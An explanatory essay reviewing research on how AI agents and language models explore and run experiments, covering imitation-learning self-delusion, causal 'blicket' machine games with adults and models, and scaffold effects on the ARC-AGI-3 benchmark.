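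The first experiment used five variables, A to E, linked by causes that changed from one episode to the next. The agent could set one variable at a time to a high or low value. It had five steps to explore, and then it received a cue indicating which variable to make as large as possible. It learned only by imitating records of an expert. D never affected E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 causal structures that the records could contain, but in the test, setting D was the main way to change E.

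An agent that had only memorized what affects what would not have used D to raise E. The trained agent came close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the best policy more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or acting on the strongest correlation.

In two follow-up experiments, Lampinen and colleagues showed that this success depended on setting variables and on training with many causal structures. The agent did much worse when it could only watch the variables, both in training and in the test. It handled new causal structures less well when the training records covered only 428, and poorly when they covered 195, so a few textbook examples would not have been enough.

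The second experiment had ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert tested only them. The agent learned to set each marked variable once and leave the rest alone, even for sets of five that had never appeared together in training. This plan is more flexible than testing everything in order, but a researcher usually has to work out which variables matter, whereas the cue gave the agent this information.

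### The test with Chinchilla

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. It played a game in which either the colour, shape or texture of objects earned a reward, but the player wasn't told which. In one example, the player faces three identical white striped squares, turns one pink, chooses it and gets nothing, so the feature isn't colour. The player then faces three black striped ellipses, turns one into a trapezoid and gets a reward, so the feature is shape. After a third trial, on texture, the player faces three objects that are each unique in a different way and should pick the one with the unique shape.

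The prompt contained four complete games in which the secret feature was always one of the same two. Chinchilla then played a game in which the secret feature was the third. It succeeded well above chance, but only when the examples included written explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning. It also did far better than chance when the last round had a fourth object, which none of the examples had.

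The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture, so Chinchilla could copy the plan. It only had to interpret for itself a pattern of successes and failures that no example contained. Performance fell drastically when the expert in the examples stopped testing as soon as it found the feature, and texture was the feature held back. Those examples never showed a test of texture, or more than one failed test in a game. Lampinen and colleagues also chose each prompt from ten candidates, picking the one with the best results on games with the two familiar features.

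They also acknowledge that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that the agent had few actions to choose from. They acknowledge that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning in people, animals and machines, and they expect agents trained by acting to develop more reliable strategies.

### Experts who know and experts who have to find out

Lampinen and colleagues trained such an imitator from demonstrations alone, which Ortega and colleagues say is not possible in general. Both results hold because the experts who gave the demonstrations are in different positions.

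Ortega's expert knows the answer before acting, whereas Lampinen's expert has to explore first. It starts with a randomly chosen variable and sets each one high or low at random. These actions are equally likely under every hidden causal structure, so they drop out of Bayes' rule, just as $q$ did above, and an imitator can condition on its own exploratory actions without deluding itself. By the time it pursues the goal, the results of the experiments are in its context, and little that matters is still hidden.

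The prize-or-frog game would work the same way with a different expert. If the person opening boxes had been guessing, half the records would show a frog. A model trained on those records would predict the prize with probability 1/2 after choosing a box itself, and its training data would include what happens after a frog is found.

So it matters whether the people in the records knew more than the agent will know. In a debugging log, the programmer runs each test before knowing the answer. People who write textbooks and journal articles usually know the conclusion before they begin, and they leave out many of the failed attempts. A student who read only textbooks and articles would also get a poor idea of how to search for an answer, though students usually get to try things as well.

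*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sorts of demonstrator directly. People steered a robot arm to fit a peg into a hole. Some could see the hole in the camera picture. For others, software masked its shape, so they had to try different positions. The stored pictures showed the hole in both cases, so the two sets of records differed only in what the people did. Robots trained on square and star pegs then tried two new shapes, a plus and an ellipse. Those that had copied people who couldn't see the hole's shape succeeded 100% and 96% of the time, compared with 20% and 17% for those that had copied fully informed people.

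The robots could see the hole themselves, so self-delusion didn't cause the low scores. More likely, the first group had copied movements that suited particular shapes, while the second had copied a way of searching. Limiting what the people could see also helped only up to a point. When the experimenters instead hid the scene under heavy random noise, the people succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robots that copied them did badly on most shapes.

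Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found something similar in a language model. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve mathematics problems, sometimes with a full solution in the prompt. The model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per answer on average without the solution, and about 9 times with it. They then trained the model on 800 correct answers, either all written without a solution in the prompt or all written with one, and tested it without solutions. Its score on the AIME 2024 contest fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the answers written without a solution, and to 20.2% after training on those written with one.

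All the answers in both sets were correct, so the damage came from how they reached the result. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned a confident style that assumes information it won't have. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, says that "a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating." Length may explain part of the fall, since the answers written with access to a solution averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000.

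### Training a model on its own actions

Companies now train most language models further by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's own successful actions more likely. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised a model's AIME 2024 score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

In theory, such training should also help with self-delusion, because when a model practises on its own games, the actions in the records come from a player who knew no more than the model does. Douglas and colleagues prove that in a simple setting this removes the delusion without any expert. They tested it with a padlock that has fifteen switches. Ten had the same correct positions in every game, and the other five changed at random. The experts in the records always knew the whole code. A small model trained on those records learned the ten fixed positions, guessed the rest, and expected the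 lock to open. Douglas and colleagues then trained it on its own games, with failures marked as failures. It stopped expecting success, and the gap between its expectations and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. But it did not get much better at searching for the code, and opened the lock 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.3% before.

They also describe a second way in which imitation goes wrong. In a three-round game, a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and anything else loses. If people play at random, only one in four who start with a diamond will complete the three, so twice as many winners start with a heart. A model trained to imitate those winners will therefore start with a heart two times in three, even though it would go on to win if it started with a diamond. It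 plays as if a worse player were going to take over. An agent with this fault would avoid any plan that needs several good moves in a row, including many experiments. Practice helps here too. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of training on its own games raised a small model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

### Whether current models still do it

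These were small models playing toy games. The evidence for large language models is less direct. The closest test is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice that supposedly came from another model and asked for a final answer. At that point, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blanked out, it never changed its answer.

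The model learned nothing new about the city from seeing its own answer, since the answer came from weights it still had. It was therefore treating its own choice as evidence, which Ortega and colleagues warn against. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, showed the same bias. But the mechanism seems to differ from the one in the prize-or-frog game, where the model mistakes its own choice for an expert's. When Kumaran and colleagues presented the first answer as another model's, the effect vanished. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So the model did distinguish its own choices from others', and gave its own too much weight. People also show this bias, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

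Other studies look at mistakes that are already in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models, including larger ones, make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. However, *Contextual Drag* (2026) found the problem in reasoning models on other tasks. Given a failed attempt at a problem, they tended to fail in a similar way, even when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect. The strongest models were less affected. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven models on hard science questions and found that more than 75% of the wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the context. Some of those mistakes were presented as the user's and others as the model's own, so this looks like a general tendency to copy rather than confusion about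 who acted.

Slot-machine games are a closer match. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that models often repeat whichever action is most frequent in their context even when it pays badly, much like the agent that stayed with machine 3. The paper attributes this to training on text and proposes reinforcement learning to fix it. A larger model, Gemma2 27B, avoided this habit but settled too early on whatever had paid best so far. Training on such games doesn't necessarily prevent settling too early. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained models stopped exploring sooner than the original model and abandoned the best machine more often. As with the padlock, a model can lose a false belief about its own actions and still explore badly.

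None of these experiments isolates self-delusion. To do that, an experimenter would show a model the choices of someone with hidden knowledge, let the model choose without that knowledge, and ask it how likely its choice is to succeed. A current reasoning model would probably answer 1/2 if the prompt explained the two boxes, since it could write down that it had guessed. It is harder to predict its answer when nothing in the context mentions that the people it learned from knew more than they wrote.

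## Adults and models testing the same unknown machine

Models that stop exploring too early or trust their first answers too much may only be doing what people do. Testing this requires giving people and models the same problem. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated machine and four objects, some of which can switch the machine on. The player tests any combination of objects by putting them on the machine and seeing whether it turns on. The player has to work out which objects matter, and whether any one of them is enough (the "any" rule) or the machine needs all of them at once (the "all" rule).

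Psychologists have used machines like this since 2000 to study how children learn about causes, and they usually call the objects that affect the machine blickets. Samiei and colleagues called them nexioms so that nobody would bring expectations from earlier studies. The player has to choose tests, interpret the results and decide when to stop, as an experimenter does, but the puzzle is small enough that we can calculate how useful each test is.

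### How much a test can reveal

Suppose the player knows that exactly two of the four objects matter. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes 12 hypotheses. A test's information gain measures how much its result shrinks this set. If $N$ hypotheses fit the evidence before the test and $M$ still fit afterward, the gain is $\log_2(N/M)$ bits.

If the player tests object 1 alone, the machine turns on only if the rule is "any" and object 1 is in the pair, which is true of three hypotheses. Turning on would leave those three, a gain of 2 bits. Staying off would leave nine, a gain of only 0.42 bits. Before the test, the player can expect on average

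$$\tfrac{3}{12}\log_2\tfrac{12}{3} + \tfrac{9}{12}\log_2\tfrac{12}{9} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

Testing two objects together is better. The machine turns on under five of the "any" hypotheses and one of the "all" hypotheses, so either result rules out half of the 12 hypotheses.

| Objects on the machine in the first test | Hypotheses under which it turns on | Average gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
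| 1 | 3 of 12 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 6 of 12 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 of 12 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 12 of 12 | 0 |

A test with two possible results can yield at most one bit of information on average. Four well-chosen tests are always enough to find the answer.

Samiei and colleagues count 32 hypotheses because they don't assume that exactly two objects matter. Any of the 16 possible sets of objects could be the right one, under either of the two rules. Testing two objects first is still better than testing one. If a machine with no nexioms never turns on, testing two gives almost 1 bit of information on average, compared with about 0.86 for one.

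Adults in the study ran 9.6 tests on average under the "all" rule and 6.4 under the "any" rule. Samiei and colleagues explain that "all" rules take more evidence to identify. If one object alone turns the machine on, that object matters, but when two objects together turn it on, either might have been enough by itself.

But the two rules are mirror images, so neither is harder in itself. Under an "all" rule, the player can start with all four objects on the machine and take one away. If the machine turns off, that object matters. The "all" rule is harder only for someone who starts with an empty machine and adds objects. If she tests the four objects one at a time, the machine stays off every time, and the 12 hypotheses shrink to 9, then 7, then 6, and stay at 6 after the fourth test, so she gains only one bit of information from four tests. The extra tests people needed therefore probably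 reflect how they explored.

### Exploring, watching and proposing

The study had 306 adults, divided equally into three groups. Half of each group worked on one rule and half on the other. Explorers chose their own tests and stopped when they liked. Each observer watched the tests and results of one explorer. Proposers came up with their own tests but received the results of a matched explorer's tests instead.

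Under the "all" rule, 69% of explorers named exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of observers and 12% of proposers. When asked which rule the machine followed, 82% of explorers, 69% of observers and 57% of proposers answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Explorers and observers had the same evidence. An explorer doesn't know the answer when she picks a test, so her choice contains no hidden clue of the kind that misled the imitators in the prize-or-frog game. An ideal reasoner would do equally well in either group, so the gap between the groups comes from how people use evidence. The gap also casts doubt on earlier findings that adults are bad at "all" rules, because the adults in those studies only watched.

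Part of the gap may come from how the design pairs people. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, recounts an old objection to such experiments, that the outcomes suit the behaviour of the partner in control better than the other's. An explorer tests her own guesses and stops when she is satisfied, but an observer with a different guess may need one more test and cannot run it.

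The proposers' result is harder to interpret because, besides not seeing the outcomes of their own tests, they may have received false evidence. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning tests is not enough, and that a learner has to see the outcome of the test she chose. But suppose the machine needs objects 1 and 2 together. A proposer asks to test object 3, while the matched explorer tests 1 and 2 and the machine turns on. If the proposer takes that result as the answer to her own test, she wrongly learns that object 3 can switch the machine on by itself, and even perfect reasoning would then lead her to rule out the correct hypothesis.

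The scores suggest that this happened. Observers had no control over the tests either, so a lack of control by itself should have left proposers at about the observers' 45%. Proposers scored 12%, which is close to guessing: a guess would succeed 6% of the time among all 16 sets of objects and 17% among the six pairs. The experiment as described can't separate the harm of losing control from the harm of being misinformed. Showing proposers which objects the explorer had tested, along with the result, would have made a better comparison.

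### How the models did

Six language models played as explorers. Each played 24 games under each rule, four for each possible pair of objects. A game counts as a success if the player gets both the objects and the rule right.

| Player | Successes, "any" rule | Successes, "all" rule | Average tests in successful "all" games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult explorers | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
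| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12.0 |

GPT-5 solved 92% of the "all" games, compared with 67% for adults, and its successful games took slightly fewer tests than theirs. GPT-5's 24 games are weaker evidence than results from 24 separate people would be, because they repeat six puzzles at a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Still, they show that a language model agent can choose useful tests, read the results correctly and stop at a reasonable point, at least in a puzzle with four objects and two rules.

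The other models range from about the adult level to almost complete failure. People seem to fail partly because they stop testing too early. Adults who solved the "all" game ran 11.2 tests on average, while adults overall averaged 9.6, which implies that those who failed stopped after an average of about six.

Under the "all" rule, GPT-5 did better than the full group of 51 adults, which is the informative comparison. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models trail the "top-performing" humans under this rule, but they define those humans as participants with perfect accuracy. The label covers six people under each rule, although 34 adults met the definition under the "all" rule. Selecting six of GPT-5's 22 successful games in the same way would also give a perfect score.

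### Do models gain from choosing their own tests?

The paper also states that language models "do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions". Measuring such a gain would require comparing a model that chooses its tests with the same model watching someone else's, as Samiei and colleagues did with people. They describe no such observation trials for models, and in all 288 model games the model chose its own tests. The results show that some models do badly when they choose their own tests, but those models might do even worse as observers.

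The comparison would also mean something different for a model. A person who watches an explorer doesn't see her thoughts, but a second copy of GPT-5 could receive the complete record of a game, including all the reasoning. It would then have the same weights and context as the copy that played, so both would assign the same probability to any given answer. If a model gains from choosing its own tests, the gain must therefore come from what ends up in its context, such as tests that suit its guesses or the reasoning it wrote while planning them.

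Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, compared models with and without the ability to intervene. Each hidden system has four to seven variables, some of which affect others. The agent receives a table of 15 to 50 noisy measurements, and in one version of the task it can also set a few variables and see how the others respond. It then draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. The score combines the share of its arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it found.

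Interventions barely changed GPT-5.4's score, from 22.6% to 22.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 36.1% to 31.7%. The score of a standard statistical procedure, with a simple rule for choosing what to set, rose from 13.6% to 42.7%. Part of that rise reflects a low starting score, because the procedure leaves many arrows undecided without interventions. But the rise also shows that the interventions gave usable information, which the models mostly failed to use.

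This is weak evidence that models don't consistently gain from acting. Drawing random arrows scores 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance in either version. The models also had to read the raw numbers by eye, which has little to do with choosing experiments. Deb and colleagues present the results as a check on their benchmark.

*AgentIdeaBench* (2026), which asks models to propose scientific hypotheses, found evidence on the other side. One of its controls compared agents that searched for papers over several turns with the same models given those papers all at once. The searching agents scored 0.26 points higher and won 60% of the comparisons. This control is close to the comparison between explorers and observers, because both versions had the same material. However, the searching agents also had several turns to think, and searching for papers is not experimenting. Nobody has yet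 reported the obvious test, in which one copy of a model plays the machine game and another reads only the first copy's tests and results.

### The bias towards "any"

All six models and the adults did worse under the "all" rule. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) had already found that models playing a text version of the game reliably recognized "any" rules but struggled with "all" rules, even when the evidence for "all" was as good or better. The bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompts, and performance fell further as the games became more complex. The models' conclusions were more like those of adults than young children, who in earlier studies accepted "all" rules more readily than adults did. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up the bias from text written by people.

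A player's biased beliefs can also distort her choice of tests. In the calculation above, both rules were equally likely at the start. Suppose instead that the player is 90% sure of an "any" rule. She now expects a single object to turn the machine on 45% of the time and a pair to do so 77% of the time. Given those odds, she would expect to learn 0.99 bits from testing one object and 0.78 from testing two. Testing objects one at a time is therefore sensible given her beliefs, but if the rule is really "all", those tests will reveal very little.

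GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the model's beliefs by having it list hypotheses, discard duplicates and give each remaining one equal probability. The model then chooses actions to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, removes those that the results contradict, and repeats. In games with eight objects, models explored better and answered better when they started with more distinct hypotheses. With enough hypotheses, they did no worse under "all" rules than under "any" rules. The models' weights stayed the same, so they already had the ability to find "all" rules but didn't use it by default.

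Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, found no bias in the basic game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every game under both rules without special software. Alderete and colleagues named the two possible rules in their prompt at the start, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues mentioned only "some hidden rule" in theirs. The two studies also tested different models, so the prompt may not fully explain the different results.

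A related weakness appears in a number game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player learns that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and proposes other triples to work out the rule. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, because the actual rule is any three increasing numbers, so neither test reveals that the guess is too narrow. To discover that, the player has to test a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

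Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of this game to eleven language models. Most of the tests the models proposed fitted their current guess, and models that more often tried to break their guesses found the rule more often. The same was true of people in Wason's experiment. Adapting advice that helps people into prompts that encouraged models to look for counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Training some models on the resulting behaviour also helped them in the blicket game, which they hadn't practised.

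These biases make agents worse at research, but they can't separate agents from human researchers, because people have them too.

### Rules that nobody mentioned

Every calculation so far assumes that the true answer is on the list of hypotheses, but researchers often can't assume that. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 85 children aged four and five played freely with a three-object version of the machine. The children usually switched it on within half a minute, then kept testing for several more minutes. They often repeated a combination, sometimes placing the objects in a different order.

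If the 12 listed hypotheses are the only possibilities, repeating a test gives no new information. It is useful if the machine might be unreliable or if order might matter. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children may have been considering such possibilities, though some may simply have enjoyed making the machine light up.

Alderete and colleagues tested whether agents can go beyond the rules they were given. Their main game has five objects, and the machine at first needs A and B together to turn on. After it has turned on three times, the rule changes without notice. In the hardest version, the machine then needs C, D and E together. They compared Sonnet 4.5 on its own with two scaffolds. One gave it a written four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence, and verify the conclusion. The other added a monitor, a second model that checked for signs of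 trouble, such as a rule that had worked and then stopped working. When the monitor detected such signs, the software added a new stage to the plan and told the agent that the rule appeared to have changed.

In games where the agent saw at least one result after the rule changed, Sonnet 4.5 alone found the new rule in 22 of 30, Sonnet 4.5 with the plan in 31 of 33, and Sonnet 4.5 with both the plan and the monitor in 41 of 43. The monitor helped mainly by stopping the agent from answering too soon. With the plan alone, the agent answered just after the rule changed, before seeing any sign of the change, in 14 of 50 games. Adding the monitor reduced this to 3 of 50.

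Without a scaffold, Sonnet 4.5 revised its set of hypotheses when the evidence demanded it in 22 of 30 games. This result, from Alderete and colleagues, counts against a strong reading of their claim that current agents lack this ability. In the other eight games, Sonnet 4.5 noticed the change but didn't narrow down the new rule, and answered that all five objects mattered. It could have found the three that mattered in five removals by starting with all five objects on the machine and removing them one by one, putting each back if the machine turned off.

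The scaffold's designers also wrote its four possibilities in advance, including a rule change, an effect of order and an unreliable machine, and the monitor only selected among them. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing whether an agent that encounters rule changes in several games comes to expect them in the next.

The agent didn't always benefit from having a suitable possibility written in advance. When order mattered, the full scaffold succeeded in 30% of games and Sonnet 4.5 alone in 20%, a difference that could easily be chance. In another version, the right pair of objects worked only 70% of the time. The monitor detected the unreliability in 77% of these games, but the full scaffold found the answer in 73% of them, compared with 77% for Sonnet 4.5 alone. Detecting the unreliability didn't help the agent distinguish a pair that had failed by chance from one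 that never works. Making that distinction requires repeating tests and counting the results.

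## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Players of the machine game at least knew that they had to find out what switched the machine on. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games, nobody tells players what the keys do, what the rules are or what counts as winning. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains how its staff built the games. The foundation makes tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills compared with people.

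The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and a language model receives it as text. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell, and then sees the new grid. Nothing changes while the player thinks, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as green for "go". They assumed only that the player understands objects, simple geometry and physics, and the idea that some things on the screen may have goals of their own.

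*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an early version of one game, ls20. The player moves around and has to discover that one object changes the shape of a key, and that the exit opens when the shape is right. The second level adds objects that refill the player's limited supply of steps, the third gives the key a colour, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the map. Each level builds on what the player learned in the previous ones.

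ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 others, which it calls semi-private, and keeps another 55 for a competition. It made both hidden sets harder than the public set and deliberately different from it.

### Counting actions

The score compares how many actions a player needs with how many people needed. ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is $h$ and the agent takes $a$ actions, the agent's score for the level is

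$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions (an invented example). An agent completes the first level in 10 actions, the second in 20 and the third in 40, and never completes the fourth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.0625, 0 and 0. Later levels count for more, with level 2 worth twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The score for the game is therefore

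$$E = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0.25 + 3 \cdot 0.0625}{1+2+3+4+5} \approx 0.11$$

or 11%, even though the agent completed three of the five levels. Completing those three at the human pace would have earned 40%. The overall score is the average across games.

ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning steps or tool calls as actions, so the score measures how much experience of a game the player needs. This is close to measuring how much the player learns from each experiment.

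ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that it accepted only games that at least two of the ten people completed. A forum user, momom2, objects that the baseline comes only from people who succeeded, which guarantees humans a high score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The first version of the baseline was stricter because it used the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could then dominate a player's score, so the foundation made the baseline less sensitive to exceptional performances.

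### From 0.50% to 62.7%

The table gives official scores on the 55 semi-private games. All the models used ARC Prize's standard scaffold (the foundation calls it a harness), which provides no tools and carries the model's written reply over to the next turn.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at the release in March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
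| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

In the paper that introduced the test, ARC Prize attributed the gap between people and models partly to the models' weakness at exploring and at revising hypotheses. Much of the gap had closed six months later, so the first scores can't be taken as evidence of a difference in kind.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize credited this to better logical reasoning and noted that the model rewrote puzzles as algebra and worked out its own equations for reflections.

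Astra took this further. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the time, the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Other notes list the order in which to extend and retract several mechanisms. With notes like these, a model can work out the result of a plan before carrying it out.

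### Seeing an effect and missing the rule

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks at why earlier models did so badly. The foundation reviewed 160 replays from the public games, each showing the model's actions next to its reasoning. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for every game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

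Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container, and by step 6 it had observed another key applying the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and scored 0%.

The models also mistook the games for ones from their training data. GPT-5.5 took ls20, the game with the key and the exit, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted actions testing it as if it were that game. Knowledge from training can therefore lead a model to run the wrong experiments.

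Winning a level could reinforce a mistaken theory of the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. The first win was consistent with the wrong theory and so didn't expose it, like a confirming test in Wason's number game.

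The two models failed in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to use it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus understood the mirror by step 4 and won the first level. On the second level, at step 227, it discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but then it turned to rules it had made up about punching holes.

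These accounts rely on what the models wrote, which may not match how they chose their actions. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize took its explanations from separate runs designed to elicit them.

### What the scaffold discards

OpenAI also examined replays to find out why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, and blamed much of the model's confusion on the scaffold. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply, but the standard scaffold discarded it after every action. Sol could therefore see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the context held at most about 42 grids.

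OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with two settings that OpenAI uses in its products. The first keeps the private reasoning in the context. The second, called compaction, summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this result and ran the test itself, but the model and the games were the same in both runs.

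ARC Prize later made a similar comparison with Astra on the semi-private games. Its second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The rows show how much reasoning the testers told the model to do.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
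| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to how well Astra did. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard scaffold and maximum reasoning. On the runs that succeeded with both scaffolds, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

The bottom row casts doubt on the idea that preserving the hidden reasoning made the difference. If the "none" setting switches hidden reasoning off, there was nothing to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, so most of that gain probably came from compaction. The standard scores also suggest this. Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the standard scaffold keeps. Someone would have to turn on preserved reasoning and compaction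 one at a time to separate their effects.

The two settings also prevent different losses. When the scaffold drops an old grid, the model loses an observation that it can't recover by thinking, unless a note recorded what mattered. If old reasoning is dropped instead, the model can redo it from the remaining observations, but this uses more tokens. This fits OpenAI's observation that Sol thought for a long time before each action because it had to work the game out afresh.

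Lost memory may explain some of the failures in the replays, but it can't explain all of them. By step 227 of ar25, the first level had probably disappeared from Opus 4.7's context, apart from anything it had copied into later notes. But in cd82, Opus saw the container turn and the paint go on within two steps of each other, and both observations were still in its context. In ka59, it had the wrong theory before it finished the first level.

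### Which system to compare with a person

ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold as a fair way to compare models from different companies because it gives them all the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize gave a similar reply when OpenAI published its results for Sol, saying that official scores leave out provider-specific settings.

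A scaffold that is fair for comparing two models may not be fair for comparing a model with a person. The people in ARC Prize's testing centre could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier without writing it down. The standard scaffold removes that ability from a model that normally has it. The Provider Adapter restores some of it, which makes the test closer to the one people took. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency in actions to keep distinguishing people from AI systems.

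Still, the standard score measures a skill that matters in research, because a model that loses its private thoughts has to decide what it will need to know later and write it down clearly, as a scientist does in a laboratory notebook. Astra did this much better than earlier models but lost over a third of the available score.

A scaffold can also give a model tools that the human testers didn't have. ARC Prize tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold in which the model can write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find paths, another for combat, a third for the patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw. The fourth program automates an experimenter's task of comparing predictions with results. The human testers had no computer to program and no scratch pad, and ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance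 of the model and its tools.

Scaffolds can contain too much of the designer's knowledge of the games. ARC Prize published one that scores 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human play, and any model would do equally well with it. A subtler example is a Duke University team's scaffold, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize concludes that such designs don't transfer to unfamiliar games.

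ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores on the public games for many scaffolds. An entry called Retrodict, which scored 99.9%, requires the model to show that a proposed rule reproduces everything recorded so far before it may take another action. This is good scientific practice, but a person built it into the scaffold. An entry that ARC Prize made from a general-purpose agent with memory and code tools scored only 5.2%. This suggests that adding tools is not enough, although the entries also use different models.

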